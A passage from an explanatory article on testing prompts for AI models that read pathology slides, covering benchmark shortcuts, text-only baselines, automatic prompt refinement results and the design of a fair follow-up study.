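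Larger models have similar weaknesses, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025), a summary of stress tests on six leading models, including GPT-5, and six medical benchmarks. The study, which later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, found that models often answered correctly after the researchers removed the images, yet changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. It also found that the benchmarks measure quite different things, although people treat their scores as interchangeable. A prompt refined on one benchmark may therefore not help on another.

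Such tests can exaggerate fragility if they alter only the questions a model first answered correctly. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a robustness audit that does this with 16 models on MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark. Some of those first answers will have been lucky, so the score would fall somewhat even after a harmless change. A fair comparison would also rerun the questions each model got wrong.

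### Right answers without the slide

If a model can answer a benchmark's questions from their wording, a better score may have nothing to do with the images. *PathoJev* gives an example from the pathology benchmark PathVQA. The table shows accuracy on PathVQA's 3,362 yes-or-no questions.

| Model | With the image | Without the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathoJev-9B | 94.6% | 62.1% | 32.5 points |
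| PathoJev-27B | 95.1% | 86.2% | 8.9 points |

The two models score almost equally with images, but without them the larger model still answers most questions correctly, while the smaller one does only moderately better than guessing. The developers had trained both on other PathVQA questions, so the larger model may have learned more from regularities in their wording. It may still use the image when it has one, but its 95.1% score is poor evidence of how well it interprets tissue images.

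This matters for a prompt that adds a point or two. If PathoJev-27B gained 1.5 points on PathVQA after an instruction to examine the slide carefully, the extra correct answers could come from better use of the slide or of the question's wording. Running the prompts with and without that instruction, but with no images, would help separate the two, because any gain that remained could not have come from the slides.

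MEDSYN has some protection against this problem. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 to match the four options in length, structure and terminology. They also repeatedly looked for and removed shortcuts that gave away the right answer. However, they don't report accuracy with all the images removed, so it is unclear how well this worked.

The PathoJev study also includes a test that wording alone cannot solve. Each statement, taken from a pathology report, is matched with two slides, one for which it is true and one for which it is false. A model passes if it gives the statement a higher probability for the right slide. Across 117,377 pairs, a text-only version scored 0.511, where 0.5 is chance. The 9B and 27B models scored 0.728 and 0.729, so the advantage the larger model had on PathVQA without images disappeared on this test. The labels are imperfect, because software derived them from the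 reports and nobody checked each statement by hand, but the design is well suited to testing a pathology-first prompt.

### Prompts that worked on new images

Refining a prompt can also produce large gains that hold up in a fair test. *Adaptive Diagnostic Reasoning Framework for Pathology with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2025) introduced RECAP-PATH, a method that searches for better prompts automatically. The model first describes a tissue image, then classifies it using both the image and the description. After each round, the model reviews some of its mistakes on labelled images and proposes new instructions for the description. The method keeps the prompts with the most varied medical vocabulary in early rounds and the most accurate prompts in later rounds.

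Hong and colleagues refined the prompts on 30 images per category from BRACS, a breast cancer dataset, and tested them on about 80 others per category. The table shows accuracy on the test images. DCIS is early cancer still confined to the milk ducts.

| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash, first prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash, refined | GPT-4o, first prompt | GPT-4o, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or invasive cancer | 71.87% | 91.25% | 52.25% | 80.25% |
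| DCIS or invasive cancer | 82.50% | 87.81% | 59.50% | 89.50% |
| All three | 60.28% | 77.78% | 52.00% | 63.78% |

This search involves far more trial and error than Chen and colleagues report, and would badly inflate a score on the images used for refining. But the search did not use the test images to choose prompts, so it could not have favored prompts that happened to score well on them. The gains are also much too large to be due to chance, except for Gemini's gain of about five points on the second task, which amounts to eight or nine images.

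Part of the improvement resembles the shift in MedGemma's answers. With the first prompt, the model classified too much tissue as invasive, and refinement made its errors more balanced. The refined prompts also listed features to look for, such as cells invading the surrounding tissue, abnormal nuclei and dividing cells. The pathology-first prompt specifies which image matters most but gives no features for telling one disease from another.

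Hong and colleagues refined a separate prompt for each dataset they tried, and they caution that a prompt refined on one breast cancer dataset may not work on another. For one dataset, they split 200 images at random, which could put images from the same patient in both halves. A hospital that always prepares and scans its slides in the same way could still reasonably refine a prompt on its own cases, provided it checked the prompt on later patients and again whenever the scanner or model changed.

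A general instruction can also help, without an elaborate search. In *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) showed models a tissue image and asked which of two others was more similar to it. The right choice had the same type of tissue but came from another slide or hospital. The wrong one had a different type of tissue but came from the same source as the first image and often shared its colouring. One prompt told the model to compare cells and tissue structure and ignore staining, and the other only asked which image was more similar.

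| Dataset | Model | Minimal prompt | Biology-focused prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HER2ST | Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 54.9% |
| HER2ST | GPT-5 Nano | 56.0% | 57.0% |
| CAMELYON16 | Gemini 3 Flash | 66.8% | 70.5% |
| CAMELYON16 | GPT-5 Nano | 55.5% | 59.0% |

The biology-focused prompt did better in all four comparisons. This would happen by chance one time in 16 if the comparisons were independent, but they are not quite independent because both models were tested on the same images. The bigger problem is that the minimal prompt doesn't specify what kind of similarity counts, while the longer prompt does. Two pink images are similar in colour, so a model that matches them on that basis has not necessarily misread the tissue. MEDSYN's question doesn't have this ambiguity because it asks for the most likely diagnosis.

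Prompts can also supply a missing fact. *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design* (Sharma, Alagha and colleagues, 2025) compared nine prompts on 3,507 slides from the digestive system. Some named the exact organ, some said only "digestive system", and one gave no location. Performance fell as the location became less precise, and the best result came from CONCH, a pathology model, given a precise location. This gradual decline is better evidence than a single comparison because it links the score to the information in the prompt. A pathologist would normally know the organ too, so naming it does not give the model an unfair clue.

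### A sound test

To test whether the pathology-first prompt improves diagnosis, a researcher would settle on its wording and the main comparison before collecting new cases. Without a main comparison, the researcher could choose whichever result looked best. With six independent comparisons at the 5% level, a useless prompt would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result. The cases should also be more recent than the model's training data, because a model may reproduce a published diagnosis from that data, and some of MEDSYN's cases date from 2015.

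The main comparison should use only cases with pathology images, since the instruction applies only to those. If half of all cases have such images and the entire gain comes from them, an overall gain of 1.5 points is a gain of 3 points in that half. If one in ten of those answers changes, the test needs about 870 cases with pathology images rather than 3,500 mixed cases. For open models, the researcher could also measure the probability the model assigns to the right diagnosis, which can reveal smaller effects.

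Clinicians who do not know the prompt should write the wrong options. For some cases, they could write one set that a reader can rule out from the tissue and another that requires the history or a scan to rule out. The pathology-first prompt should help on the first set without doing much harm on the second.

Each remaining part of the test checks a different explanation for a gain.

| Test | Result that supports the rule | Result that points elsewhere |
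|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt on new cases | Accuracy rises again | No gain: the first result was probably luck or a fit to the original cases |
| Neutral prompt of equal length | It gains less than the pathology-first prompt | Equal gain: extra words or emphasis may explain the improvement |
| Prompt that puts CT first | It gains less where tissue settles the diagnosis | Equal gain: any emphasis on images may help |
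| Cases without pathology images | Accuracy stays about the same | Similar gain: the wording affects answers without any tissue to examine |
| Slides swapped for those of another listed disease | Answers move towards the new slide's disease more than under the neutral prompt | No extra movement: the instruction has not made the slide more influential |
| A second benchmark from another source | A similar gain | No gain: the rule may suit the first benchmark's cases or options |

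Finding no gain counts against the rule only if the test had enough cases to detect one. With 100 new cases, a useful prompt could easily appear to have no effect.

The swapped slides need particular care, because the model succeeds on them by giving the wrong diagnosis for the patient. If a lung cancer slide replaced the Timișoara biopsy, a model that only became less certain, or changed its diagnosis to tuberculosis, would have reacted to the swap without reading the new tissue correctly. Swapping slides tests whether the slide influences the diagnosis and whether the model reads it correctly, but the unaltered cases are needed to show whether that influence helps patients.

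Some results would be more informative together than alone. If the pathology-first and neutral prompts both gained three points on new cases, a developer might still use the neutral wording but would have no reason to rank pathology above other evidence. If the pathology-first prompt made slides more influential but accuracy stayed the same, the model's reading of tissue would not justify the extra weight. If accuracy rose on MEDSYN-like cases but fell on ordinary hospital cases, the rule might be useful for difficult biopsies and harmful as a default.

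Passing all of these tests would justify trying the prompt with doctors. *Position*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that benchmarks should be used to find promising methods, not to justify deploying them. It points out that many medical AI systems with high accuracy on past cases have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients. For a pathology-first prompt, the next study would compare doctors' final diagnoses with and without the instruction, and record how often it led them to order a second biopsy or skip one the patient needed.
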